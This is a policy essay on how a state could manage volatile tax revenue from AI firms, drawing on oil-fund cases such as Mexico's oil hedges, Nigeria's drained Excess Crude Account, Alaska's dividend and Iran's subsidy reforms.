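The two costs can be compared. Let c be the negative carry, n the number of years until the slump, s the rise in the state's borrowing rate when it comes, and m the length of the new loan in years. Leaving aside interest on interest, the reserve is cheaper if

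c × n < s × m.

With an annual carry of 1 per cent, a 3-point rise in interest rates during the slump and a ten-year loan, holding a reserve is cheaper than borrowing if the slump comes within thirty years. This comparison assumes that the state's existing debt runs for a long time at a fixed rate. If much of that debt falls due during the slump, the state has to refinance it at the higher rate, however large its reserve. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody will lend at all, which may matter more than the interest to a government that has to pay pensions on a fixed date.

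The United States, by contrast, could probably borrow more cheaply than before in a slump like the one Norway's managers modelled, because investors usually buy its bonds when shares crash. It may well do best to use an AI windfall to repay debt, or at least to borrow less. A small country whose lenders know that its budget depends on three AI firms has much more reason to hold cash. It could reasonably build the reserve first and repay debt with later revenue.

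### Mexico's insurance against cheap oil

A government can also pay someone else to take the risk. Since 2001 Mexico's treasury has bought put options on oil nearly every year. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a set price, and Mexico sets that price close to the one assumed in its budget. If oil averages less than the set price over the year, the foreign banks that sold the options pay the difference. If oil averages more, Mexico loses only what it paid for the options.

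Mexico insured 228 million barrels of oil at $79 each for 2015. The options cost $773 million and paid $6.3 billion when the price collapsed, according to *Sovereign risk manager of the year*, a profile of the finance ministry. Its options also paid out in 2016 and 2020. The deputy finance minister said the 2020 payment of $2.38 billion made up for 80 per cent of the fall in oil income, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico doubles down on its oil bet as outlook remains challenging*.

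Ma and Valencia calculate that the options have cost Mexico about 0.1 per cent of national output a year and paid out 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 per cent in the four years when it used them. Over two decades Mexico therefore paid about 2 per cent of a year's output and got back 1.6 per cent, which is roughly what a buyer of insurance should expect. In Ma and Valencia's model, about 90 per cent of the gain comes from lenders charging Mexico 0.19 percentage points less interest because they know it is insured.

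The insurance lasts only a year at a time. For 2016, with oil much cheaper, Mexico could insure its oil at only $49 a barrel, and the insurance cost about $5.14 a barrel, up from $3.39 the year before. So the options could not protect Mexico from a lasting fall in the oil price, but they did "provide additional time to do the reduction in spending", as the official Alejandro Díaz de León put it. A reserve can also do no more than give a government time to cut spending.

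Few countries have copied Mexico. Valencia, in *To Hedge or to Self-insure*, suggests that politics may be the reason, since a legislator whose district has no oil would rather spend the premium on schools. Ma and Valencia mention Ecuador, where losses on such contracts in 1993 led to a special committee to investigate allegations of corruption. A minister can expect some of the same criticism for buying insurance that never pays out, but can blame the oil market if the country is uninsured and loses money.

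### Could a state insure its AI revenue?

No established market sells insurance against a fall in AI tax revenue, and it is hard to see who would offer it. Mexico can insure against a fall in oil prices because it can't control the world price. But a government can change its own AI revenue by altering a tax rate or a deduction, so an insurer would insist on tying payouts to some outside measure instead.

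The closest product on sale today is a put option on technology shares, which pays when share prices fall. But share prices can hold up while tax revenue falls. In a price war, the AI firms' profits might vanish while cheaper AI raised the profits of thousands of other companies, and an option on a broad share index would then pay nothing. Options on single companies would follow the tax more closely, but a finance ministry would have to justify making money when its largest taxpayers collapsed. A contract on the hourly price of renting AI chips might suit a state that taxes chip makers or data centres, if enough buyers and sellers wanted to trade it.

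The price of the options might also deter a ministry. Mexico paid about 4 per cent of the insured value for 2015 and over 10 per cent for 2016. At those rates, insuring 30 billion of AI revenue would cost between 1.3 billion and 3.1 billion a year, or 13 billion to 31 billion over ten years. A reserve of 40 billion costs more to build, but the state keeps the money if the slump never comes. The banks that sold the options might also be in trouble after a crash in AI shares, when many customers would claim on the same day.

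Insurance makes most sense in the first few years, before the reserve is full. A state that saves 6 billion a year, a fifth of its average AI revenue, needs almost seven years to build a reserve of 40 billion. If it has saved 12 billion when the slump comes, even an option that covers half of the first year's shortfall would let it delay the first cut in benefits.

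## Protecting the reserve and the regulator from pressure

Filling a reserve of 40 billion would take the imaginary state almost seven years. It would hold at least one election in that time, and many people would want to spend the growing reserve. In 2005 Venezuela's government repealed the duty to make deposits into its fund. Nigeria emptied a larger fund without repealing its rules.

### How Nigeria's savings disappeared

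Nigeria opened its Excess Crude Account in 2004 to save the oil revenue that its budget had not counted on. The yearly deposit was supposed to be

(market price − benchmark price) × barrels sold,

where the benchmark is the oil price that the budget assumes.

| Date | Balance | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $5 billion | First deposit |
| 2008 | $19.7 billion | Oil averaged $101 a barrel |
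| 2010 | $2.7 billion | After the financial crisis |
| 2012 | $9.7 billion | Oil averaged $114 |
| December 2015 | $2.1 billion | Oil averaged $53 |
| June 2020 | $72 million | Pandemic |
| July 2022 | $376,655 | After a payment for navy patrol ships |
| June 2026 | $535,823 | After months of expensive oil during the Iran war |

The balances up to 2020 come from *When rainy day funds run dry* (Roy, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), except the 2015 balance, which is from NEITI's *The Case for a robust oil savings fund for Nigeria* (2017). The last two are from Nairametrics' *How Nigeria’s Excess Crude Account got depleted* (2022) and Daily Trust's *Nigeria* (2026).

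The account did work once, in 2008, when the oil price collapsed and Nigeria used it to fill the gaps in its budget, taking on little debt. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the finance minister credited with setting up the account, later said that the savings had paid for a stimulus of about 5 per cent of national output, according to Sweetcrude Reports. But although oil sold for more than $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2014, the account held only about $2 billion when the price began to fall again in June 2014.

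One reason is that parliament could shrink the deposit by raising the benchmark. For 2011 the government proposed $65 a barrel and parliament approved $75. Nigeria produced 869 million barrels that year, so the extra $10 moved about $8.7 billion from savings to the budget. Roy and colleagues estimate that such changes cost the account $28.3 billion between 2005 and 2014. The true loss was probably smaller, because they count every barrel produced and some of the oil belonged to private companies. A higher benchmark also makes withdrawals easier, because the law allows them once oil has sold below the benchmark for three months in a row. In April 2026 parliament raised the benchmark again, from $64.85 to $75.

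Some finance ministers also claimed that they owed the account money only if the country had produced as much oil as the budget assumed. By that interpretation, Nigeria would owe the account nothing for 2026, because it has produced about 1.6 million barrels a day and had budgeted for 1.84 million. Daily Trust estimates that the high oil price still brought in $3.6 billion more than planned over six months.

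From 2005 to 2015, deposits into the account totaled $201.2 billion and withdrawals $204.7 billion. NEITI reports that an official review classed two thirds of the withdrawals from the part of the account that held revenue from domestic oil sales as "unusual", meaning that they broke the account's rules. Nearly nine tenths of the money from these unusual withdrawals went on fuel subsidies.

The rules were easy to break because they had a weak legal basis. Section 162 of Nigeria's constitution requires the federal government to pay the revenue it collects into a common account, which it shares with the states and local governments. The Excess Crude Account rested on a single clause in a 2007 law, and an ordinary law can't override the constitution. The governors of the 36 states sued in 2008, and successive presidents settled by sharing out the money. According to Nairametrics, the governors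 came back for more in 2010 and 2011. The clause also didn't specify who could approve a withdrawal, how large it could be or what it could pay for. Official records name the president, the central bank and a revenue-sharing committee as the approving authority at different times.

The governors had reasonable objections to the fund. They argued that a country as poor as Nigeria already needed the money, so a rainy-day fund made little sense. They also distrusted the federal government, which made withdrawals as it pleased.

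### Protections, and what each one costs

Nigeria also has a fund that nobody has emptied, the Nigeria Sovereign Investment Authority (NSIA). Parliament created it in 2011 with its own detailed law, an independent board and outside auditors, and in 2017 it still had all of its $1.5 billion. But the government paid in nothing in 2013, 2014 or 2016, although oil averaged more than $100 a barrel in the first two of those years. One reason was that the governors had gone back to court. Deposits need as much protection as withdrawals, because trustees can guard only the money that reaches them. A state with AI revenue could have its tax authority pay a fixed share straight into the fund, before the money reaches ministers.

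A constitutional rule would have survived the governors' lawsuit, and a new majority could not quickly repeal it. But it would also be very hard to correct, and the first estimate of normal revenue from AI will probably be wrong. It would be sensible to put the duty to deposit and the conditions for withdrawal in the constitution, or in a law that needs a large majority to change, and let an expert panel revise the numbers.

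Independent trustees don't have to win elections, so they have less reason to spend the reserve to please voters. Roy and colleagues think the NSIA's managers resist politicians partly because they need a good reputation among international investors. But voters can't remove trustees who keep saving while people are in urgent need.

Published accounts cost little, and courts and journalists can do little without them, but on their own they don't stop a government from draining a reserve. Newspapers reported the balance of Nigeria's Excess Crude Account almost to the cent while governments drained it. Between 2017 and 2021, Nigeria's score for open data rose from 40 to 64 in an index of how well countries govern their resources. Its score for the conditions that let people act on such data, such as the rule of law, rose only from 31 to 34.

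Requiring parliament to approve each withdrawal at least makes ministers defend it in public. In Angola the president could approve withdrawals alone, and by 2017 the country's fund held $4.6 billion, less than the $5 billion it started with, according to NEITI. But Nigeria's parliament was one of the main causes of the trouble there, so legislators should vote on withdrawals without being able to change the price or the trend that sets the deposit.

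NEITI also recommends a limit on how much a government can withdraw, since even the NSIA's stabilisation fund may pay out everything at once. But such a limit can force benefit cuts while the fund still holds money. Suppose the imaginary state has a reserve of 40 and may use at most half of the balance each year. It covers the first shortfall of 15 and has 25 left. The next shortfall is 20, but the limit allows only 12.5, so benefits fall by 7.5. The state covers the last shortfall of 5 and still has 7.5. That remainder would be useful if the slump went on, but it would be hard to justify to people whose payments the state had cut.

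Domestic projects cause the sharpest disagreement. A minister can empty a fund by calling the spending an investment, and the state can't sell a bridge in a slump. Roy and colleagues nevertheless want Nigeria to move oil money to the NSIA, partly because it invests at home. If its fertiliser, clinics and roads help members of parliament win votes, they have a reason to keep the fund alive. That is a good argument for letting a savings fund put a fixed share into such projects, but not for letting a reserve do so, because a state that had put half of its 40 into roads would have only 20 left for pensions.

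### Bargaining with a few large payers

The firms that pay into a reserve can also put pressure on the government. Suppose the largest AI firm pays a share w of all AI revenue and asks for a tax cut of a fraction t, which the government would have to give every AI firm. If the government refuses, the firm will leave with probability p. Agreeing costs a fraction t of the revenue for certain, and refusing costs p × w on average, so agreeing looks cheaper if

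p > t / w.

In the example's fourth year, the largest firm paid half the AI revenue. If it asks the government to cut all the AI firms' payments by a fifth, the government does better to agree if it thinks the firm is more than 40 per cent likely to leave otherwise. A firm that paid only a fiftieth of the revenue could never win this cut by threatening to leave, because its departure would cost the government only a tenth as much as the cut.

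Requests for lighter rules are harder to refuse. Relaxing a safety test costs the treasury nothing, so t is zero and any believable threat is enough. The people the test protected bear the added risk, which doesn't appear in the budget.

A firm can put pressure on a government without leaving, by postponing its next data centre, which is enough to reduce equipment tax revenue in a place like Loudoun County. Governments sometimes give way without being asked. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back tax, the Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money because it wanted to defend its reputation with investors. It lost in 2024.

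Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and the state depends on the fees they pay. The business brings in about $2.2 billion, more than a third of the state budget, according to WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer signs corporate law overhaul legislation*. The governor's office puts the share at nearly 40 per cent, counting unclaimed property and the income tax of company lawyers. In early 2025 Meta, Dropbox and the investment firm Pershing Square talked openly about leaving. Governor Matt Meyer said reports of trouble were "not really accurate" but the state had to act quickly, according to WHYY's *'Shakedown'*. In March he signed a law that weakened the safeguards against founders and powerful executives making deals with their own companies.

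Delaware has 2.2 million registered entities, so by the formula none of them should have had much power. Meyer said that one departure would cost the state up to $250,000, according to WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware's Corporate Law*. It would take 88 departures of that size to lose 1 per cent of the revenue. But the government feared that many companies would leave together, because they all came for the same courts and can change their legal address cheaply. AI firms could also leave together if a neighbouring country offered all of them lighter rules.

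The new law cost Delaware's treasury nothing, since the cost falls on minority shareholders, most of whom live elsewhere. Later that year the state faced a possible shortfall of $400 million because its tax rules automatically copied new federal tax breaks for business. This time Delaware rejected the breaks despite warnings that firms would leave, as Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware Approves Business Tax Decoupling to Avoid Revenue Loss* (2025) reports. Two decisions don't prove a pattern, but they fit the formula. A finance ministry can be expected to defend its revenue, but the job of defending the rules has to go to someone else.

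### Does a state that lives on AI rents neglect its people?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that governments look after people because people produce taxable income and can remove a government by voting or revolting. Schools, roads and courts make workers more productive, so the state gets back some of what it spends on them. If AI does the work, the revenue comes from AI firms and the companies that use their systems. The state then earns a lot from building another power station but nothing from building another school. A state that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind states that don't. People without wages also lose the power to strike or to take their skills elsewhere, and they depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI.

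The step from "no return" to "no spending" is the weakest in the argument. Rich democracies already spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working and pay less tax than they used to. They do it because pensioners vote. So the argument holds only if people lose their political power as well as their wages.

Oil states give some evidence on this. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway is the best-known example, but the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden cautions against treating it as a model because it had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil. Norway is also a mild test, since oil money pays for only about a quarter of its budget and the state still needs its workers' taxes.

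Nigeria, a harder test, has elected its governments since 1999 and was taking most of its revenue from oil in 2005. Its voters did get a share of the money, mostly as cheap petrol. The subsidy cost about $4.8 billion a year, almost twice what the government spent on health, according to Roy and colleagues. Attempts to abolish it repeatedly failed because of strong public opposition. Elections thus kept money flowing to households without making the government invest in them, which is partly what Drago and Laine predict.

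Autocracies differ just as much in how they share resource income. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the money. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would help with AI, because a government with advanced surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear from a revolt.

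Most countries likely to collect large AI revenues are established democracies, as Norway was before oil, which is a reason for some optimism. But oil states have to develop other industries before the oil runs out, and a state that relies on AI revenue has no such deadline. Norway also kept taxing its people, whereas a government that uses AI revenue to abolish income tax or VAT gives up both a source of money and one of its reasons to care whether people prosper.

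### Owner and regulator at once

Public shareholdings are supposed to give citizens some control over the firms. In Sanders's plan, the government would use its votes and an equal number of board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". The president would nominate, and the Senate confirm, a commission of seven to cast the votes (Newsday, 2026). The political economist Todd Tucker thinks this control is a bigger reason for the plan than the money. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a trade-law blog post that quotes him, asks whether the argument applies only to the US government. People in other countries also use these systems and would have no vote.

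The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but expect the companies to influence the government instead. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they write that ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". A government that owned part of Nvidia would want it to sell more chips, at home and abroad, just as any investor would. They say Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy, but the record is more mixed than they suggest. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, though it still issues licences to look for more oil.

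They propose separating the two aims. A tax on data centres' energy use or on tokens would raise the money, and a publicly run AI model, which they call an AI Public Option, would set a standard that private firms had to match. Switzerland has already built such a model, Apertus. Its developers disclose its training data, but it is much less capable than the leading systems. The two parts of the proposal conflict somewhat, because a good public model would force private firms to cut prices, which would lower the revenue from any tax that depends on their sales.

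A state that taxes the firms still has a reason to want them to grow. Suppose lighter rules raise the example firm's sales from 100 to 110, with the same fixed costs. Profit rises from 20 to 28. If investors still value the firm at 20 times its profit, its value rises from 400 to 560.

| Claim that brings in 5 before the change | Income after it |
|---|---|
| 25 per cent profits tax | 7 |
| 5 per cent levy on sales | 5.5 |
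| 25 per cent stake that pays out 5 per cent of its value | 7 |

The state gains as much from relaxing the rules under the stake as under the profits tax, and much less under the levy. The stake also gains 40 in value on paper, which a minister would find hard to ignore.

Firms may offer the government shares in the hope of lighter regulation. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI was discussing its 5 per cent offer as political pressure on it rose. Zuckerman suggests that Altman may consider the stake a bargain if it buys "insurance against regulation". It would pay for itself if it prevented rules that would have cut the company's value by more than 5 per cent. Nobody outside the talks can know whether that is OpenAI's motive, and a company might also offer shares because it believes the public should have some.

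CEPR, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argues that President Trump already uses regulation and government contracts to put pressure on companies, and that a government stake in AI firms would give him another way to do it. A commission whose members the president nominates offers limited protection against that.

A post on a forum for effective altruists, *Is Bernie's AI sovereign wealth fund proposal good or bad*, suggests that a public fund might lead firms to give more weight to AI risks. Suppose a product would earn 10 and do 8 of damage to the public. Private owners would release it. A public that owned half the firm would gain 5 and lose 8, so it would vote against release. But the commission's accounts would include the 5 and not the 8, so the commission would need a legal duty to consider harm as well as returns. A government that wants only the money could hold non-voting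 shares and leave the rules to a separate regulator.

A yearly payment to every citizen would help protect the reserve but put more pressure on the regulator. A campaigner quoted by Itsibor (2025), in *Nigeria No Longer Saving Excess Crude Earnings*, called Nigeria's Excess Crude Account "an orphaned fund" because nobody was accountable for it. Few Nigerian households would have noticed when its last $35 million was spent on patrol ships, but they would have noticed if a yearly payment had stopped. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), a commentary for large investors, makes this point about Alaska's dividend and adds that an AI dividend would create voters who want AI firms to be profitable. It counts this as an advantage because the public would have "a reason to want the data centers to win". But a regulator who proposed delaying a dangerous model would then face millions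 of people whose payments depended on it. Paying the dividend from a broad fund that held few AI shares would keep most of the protection for the reserve and remove much of the pressure on the regulator.

The regulator's budget should come from general taxation, because a regulator funded by an AI tax would lose money whenever it restrained the firms. A large reserve also helps the government resist pressure from its largest taxpayer. If that firm pays half of the imaginary state's average AI revenue, its departure would cost the state 15 billion a year, and a full reserve of 40 billion would cover the loss for more than two and a half years.

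## Designing benefits that can shrink without unrest

With a reserve of 40 billion, the imaginary state can take five years to cut a payment from 30 billion to 10 billion. People who have planned around the money may still refuse to give it up. Economists who study when cuts lead to protest have looked mainly at total public spending and at fuel subsidies, which are in effect a benefit people receive when they buy fuel.

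### Which cuts people protest against

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, used New York Times reports to count demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 of these events in years when the government raised spending, 2.7 when it cut spending by more than 3 per cent of national output, and about 4 when it cut by 5 per cent or more. Moderate cuts and tax rises made little difference.

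Recessions could explain the pattern, because they bring both budget cuts and public anger. Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for growth, population, the political system and the previous year's unrest. An extra cut of 2.5 per cent of output still went with 0.16 more events a year per 10 million people, about a fifth more than usual. To get closer to the effect of governments' own decisions, they then used only the part of each country's cuts that could be predicted from nearby countries' cuts the year before, on the theory that finance ministers copy their neighbours. With this method, they estimated that the same cut led to 1.7 more events, about ten times the first figure. They suspect that the first figure is too low because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. But neighbouring countries also share crises and political moods, which could inflate the second. The evidence for the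 direction of the effect is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

People often protest before they have lost any money. Most of the French strikes against the 1995 Juppé Plan came in the weeks after the prime minister presented it to parliament. Italians protested in the autumn of 1994 against pension cuts planned for the following year. Governments also quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest, according to an earlier version of *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2011).

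McCulloch, Natalini and colleagues (2022), in *An exploration of the association between fuel subsidies and fuel riots*, searched English-language news from 2005 to 2018 and found violent protests over fuel in 41 countries, including seven in India and five in Indonesia. When the domestic price rose 10 percentage points faster in a month, the odds of a riot went up by about 23 per cent, from a low base. The world oil price had no clear effect, so how governments passed on price changes mattered more. Where governments let fuel prices move freely, the average change was 0.7 per cent. Governments that held prices still in more than 80 per cent of months protected people from small rises, but when they finally had to change prices, the average change was 17.3 per cent.

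This study can't fully separate cause from coincidence either. Governments tend to end a subsidy when they run out of money, and people who riot that month may be reacting to the wider crisis. The search also missed riots that only local-language papers reported. Ponticelli and Voth found the link between cuts and unrest only in full democracies, whereas McCulloch and colleagues found fewer fuel riots where people were freer to organise and complain. Neither study recorded whether a government warned people or compensated them, so the evidence on how to make a cut comes from individual cases.

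### Iran's two price rises

In December 2010 Iran raised the price of petrol fourfold and of diesel ninefold, and doubled the price of bread. The day the increases took effect passed without incident, according to Brookings' *Iran*. Bolivia and Pakistan also tried to raise energy prices that month, but both gave up because of public opposition.

Iran's government paid households before it raised prices. *Iran–The Chronicles of the Subsidy Reform* (Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin, 2011) describes how the government began putting money into their bank accounts on 19 October, two provinces at a time, while the media reported progress every day. The first deposit covered two months and came to about $90 a person. People could see the money but could not withdraw it until prices rose, which gave millions of households a reason to want the increase. On the evening of 18 December, President Ahmadinejad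 announced on television that the new prices would start at midnight, and the accounts opened the next day.

Farzin was the deputy minister in charge of the reform, so he had an interest in calling it a success. But the economist Salehi-Isfahani (2014) also reports in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that it went ahead without unrest, and his figures help to explain why. The payments to a family of four came to about 60 per cent of the minimum wage. Between 2009 and 2012 the share of Iranians in poverty fell from 10.2 to 5.1 per cent, although the economy stagnated. Fear may also have kept some people at home, since the state had put down large protests after the 2009 election.

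The scheme later went wrong because the government paid out about a third more than the higher prices brought in, and printed money to cover the gap. Inflation turned the salaried middle class against the reform, and parliament blocked further price rises. By 2014 energy prices had lost more than 60 per cent of their real value, so the subsidy had largely returned. The payment stayed at 455,000 rials a month for years, while inflation wiped out most of its purchasing power.

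In November 2019 Iran raised petrol prices again, overnight and without warning. According to USIP, an American peace institute, the price rose by 50 per cent for the first 60 litres a month and tripled for anything beyond that. The government announced compensation a day later. *Officials Confirm One Death After Protests Erupt in Iran*, from the Center for Human Rights in Iran, puts it at slightly more than 2 million rials a month for a family of five. That bought fewer than 70 litres of petrol at the tripled price, whereas the 2010 compensation had bought 325. Protests spread across the country within hours of the price rise, and Amnesty International has documented 321 people killed by security forces in five days.

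Iran's 2019 price rise was smaller than the one in 2010, so its size can't explain the difference in unrest. Compensation is the obvious candidate, but Iranians were also poorer and angrier by 2019, after renewed sanctions and a wave of protests two winters earlier.

### Cuts that failed and cuts that lasted

| Cut | What people lost | Compensation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2010 | Petrol price up fourfold | In accounts weeks earlier | No unrest |
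| Nigeria, 2012 | Petrol price more than doubled | Promised public projects | Partly reversed in two weeks |
| Saudi Arabia, 2016 | Public employees' allowances | None | Reversed in seven months |
| Alaska, 2016 | Half the yearly dividend | None | Lawsuit, no riots |
| Ecuador, 2019 | Diesel price more than doubled | Small, announced with the cut | Reversed in two weeks |
| Iran, 2019 | Petrol price up 50 to 200 per cent | Announced a day later | At least 321 dead, price kept |
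| Kazakhstan, 2022 | Vehicle gas price doubled | None | Over 220 dead, price capped |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Petrol price more than doubled | Late and patchy | Price kept so far |
| Ecuador, 2025 | Diesel price up 56 per cent | Announced with the cut, partly for transport firms | Month-long strike, price kept |
| Bolivia, 2025 | Petrol up 86 per cent, diesel over 160 | Higher minimum wage and old-age payment | Protests, price kept |
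| Syria, 2026 | Diesel price up 40 per cent | None at first | Cheaper diesel for some in five days |

President Goodluck Jonathan ended Nigeria's fuel subsidy overnight on 1 January 2012, raising the price of petrol from 65 naira a litre to more than 140. After two weeks of protests, including a general strike of about a week, he lowered it to 97. In 2022 the subsidy cost $9.7 billion, more than twice what Nigeria received in aid. President Bola Tinubu ended it on his first day in office in May 2023, with no compensation ready, and this time the higher price lasted. Governments collected the extra revenue quickly, but households have seen little of it, according to Adekaiyaoja, Nwagbo and Thibos in *Fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria*. Tinubu's main challengers in January's election say they would bring the subsidy back (Onukwue, 2026, *Fuel subsidy becomes Nigerian election battleground*). A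 government that forces a cut through without preparing people for it could still lose the saving years later.

Ecuador's President Lenín Moreno ended the subsidies on petrol and diesel together in October 2019. Protesters drove his government out of the capital, and he withdrew the decree. President Daniel Noboa dealt with the two fuels one at a time. In 2024 he raised the price of the most common petrol and let a formula adjust it each month, with increases capped at 5 per cent. Few people protested. He ended the diesel subsidy in September 2025. Indigenous organisations called a strike that lasted a month, but the change did not affect most car drivers, and the higher price stayed.

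In September 2016 Saudi Arabia cancelled many allowances for public employees, who made up a large majority of working Saudis, and cut ministers' pay by a fifth. The ministers' pay cut made the sacrifice look shared, and there was no riot, but the king still restored the allowances the following April. Officials credited better public finances, though activists had also called for protests that week. The government then changed its method. In December 2017 it began paying cash to poorer and middle-income households, days before it raised fuel prices and introduced a value-added tax, and it kept both the higher prices and the tax.

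A government may reverse an unpopular change too late to calm people. In January 2022, Kazakhstan lifted its price cap on the liquefied gas that many drivers use. Within days the government capped the price again, below the old level, and the cabinet resigned, but by then crowds were also protesting about corruption and inequality.

Syria came close to repeating this in September 2026. Protests began hours after the new prices took effect at midnight, according to Xinhua's *Protests reported in Syria amid fuel price hikes* (2026), and became the widest since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. *Syria fuel price hikes trigger widest protests since Assad fall* (Dalatey, Hasano and Makdesi, 2026) reports that about 90 per cent of Syrians live below the poverty line. It quotes one protester as saying "We don't want higher wages"; he or she wanted only cheaper fuel. Five days later the government offered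 diesel at 115 pounds a litre for heating, farming and eligible households, less than the 125 that everyone had paid before. Other buyers still had to pay the new price of 175. Protests continued, according to The Levant Files' *Syria Announces Cheaper Diesel as Fuel Protests Persist* (2026).

Compensation has to reach the people who lose from a cut. Bolivia's President Rodrigo Paz raised the minimum wage by 20 per cent when he ended fuel subsidies in December 2025, but most Bolivians work informally and have no employer bound by the minimum wage. Thousands of workers marched for three days to La Paz, where police used tear gas (Africanews, *Protests erupt in La Paz over Bolivia's fuel subsidy cuts*, 2026). Paz withdrew the wider decree but kept the higher fuel prices (LatinNews, *BOLIVIA*, 2026). In the Philippines this September, a leader of bus drivers called a single payment of about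 $80 "not enough" (Cave, *Rising Fuel Prices Set Off Anger and Protests Around the World*, 2026).

These cases aren't a fair sample, because people remember the cuts that ended in violence, and each government faced a different crisis. Still, paying compensation first has the best record among them, in Iran in 2010 and Saudi Arabia in 2017. It also makes up for a lack of trust, because people who doubt the government's promise can check their bank balance.

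The effect of advance warning is harder to judge. French and Italian protesters used the time between the announcement and the cut to organise. Iran's government discussed its reform publicly for two years but kept the date secret until a few hours beforehand. People apparently need to know early what they will receive, but the exact date of the change matters less.

Gradual changes work only if nobody has to approve each step. Before 2010, Iran tried to raise energy prices gradually, but industrial lobbies usually blocked the second increase. Ecuador's petrol price rose by a formula, so there was no new decree to fight over each month.

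A cash benefit could be easier to cut than a fuel subsidy, because lorry drivers can block a motorway the day diesel goes up and benefit recipients rarely have that power. But it could also be harder to cut, because a large cash benefit can make up most of a poor household's income, which a fuel subsidy never does.

### How Alaska halved a cash dividend

Alaska is a closer comparison, because it pays a yearly cash dividend from its oil fund. After the oil price collapsed, the state faced a deficit of more than $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. Nobody rioted, but a state senator sued, and in 2017 the state's supreme court sided with the governor.

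The cut took the same amount from everyone, so it hurt poor families most. A family of four lost about $4,000, which is 16 per cent of a $25,000 income but little more than 1 per cent of a $300,000 income. Economists at the University of Alaska estimated that year that a cut of $1,000 a person would push 12,000 to 15,000 people into poverty, about 2 per cent of the population. An income tax would have spread the loss differently, but Alaska does not have one.

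The political conflict lasted much longer than the deficit. Walker dropped out of the 2018 election, and Mike Dunleavy won it after promising full dividends and repayment of what people had missed. To pay for this, Dunleavy tried in 2019 to cut the state university's funding by about 40 per cent. He dropped most of the cut after opponents started a campaign to remove him from office. Legislators have fought over the size of the dividend in every budget since.

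Alaskans had accepted a smaller payment four years before Walker's veto. In 2012 the old formula, which averaged the fund's earnings over five years, produced a dividend of $878, and there was no comparable fight. In 2016 the formula would have produced $2,050, but the governor paid half. People seem to resent a politician breaking a rule more than a low payment that follows the rule, though one state's experience is weak evidence for that.

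### A floor of 70 and a dividend on top

If a benefit may have to shrink, the state can divide it in two. It guarantees one part, the floor, and pays for it from broad taxes such as VAT and income tax. The other part is a dividend paid from AI revenue, and it rises and falls according to a published formula.

In the running example, other taxes bring in an average of 70 billion a year, so the state sets the floor at 70 billion. This covers all of its pensions, health care and cash benefits. In the earlier example, 50 billion paid each household 500 a month, so the floor is worth 700 a month per household, counting services at cost.

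Even a floor paid from broad taxes needs a reserve, because the slump in years 5 to 7 costs the state about 28 billion in lost tax from AI staff and suppliers and in payments to new claimants. A reserve of 30 billion covers this, but protecting the 30 billion payout funded by AI revenue as well would take 68 billion. The first 30 billion of AI revenue therefore goes into the reserve, and the rest goes into a dividend fund that pays out 20 per cent of its opening balance each year. The first three rows of the table are in billions, and the table ignores interest.

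| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 45 |
| Reserve for the floor, end of year | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Dividend paid | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12.2 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 18.6 |
| Household's monthly total | 700 | 700 | 740 | 822 | 898 | 888 | 870 | 886 |
| The same if the state spends all AI revenue at once | 900 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,200 | 850 | 800 | 950 | 1,150 |

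The household loses 2 per cent of its total in its worst year. If the state saved nothing, the household would lose 29 per cent between years 4 and 5, and more in practice, because other taxes would fall too. However, saving leaves the household with an average of 187 a month less over the eight years. The state ends year 8 with about 121 billion in the two funds.

A few published triggers can replace most of the decisions that politicians would otherwise have to defend each year:

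- AI revenue refills the reserve, before any goes to the dividend fund, in the first year that it exceeds its average over the previous five years. In the example this happens in year 8.
- If the reserve ends a year below 10, VAT rises by one percentage point the next year unless parliament votes to raise the money another way. This happens after year 6.
- The state announces each dividend at least six months before it pays it. To allow this, it can base the dividend on the fund's balance a year earlier, much as Alaska's draw formula skips the latest year.

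The second trigger relies on Ponticelli and Voth's finding that tax rises provoke far less unrest than spending cuts. Their data end in 2008, and ten years later a planned rise in fuel tax set off France's yellow-vest protests. A small rise in a broad tax, announced years ahead, should be easier to accept than a jump in the price of a single good that rural drivers need.

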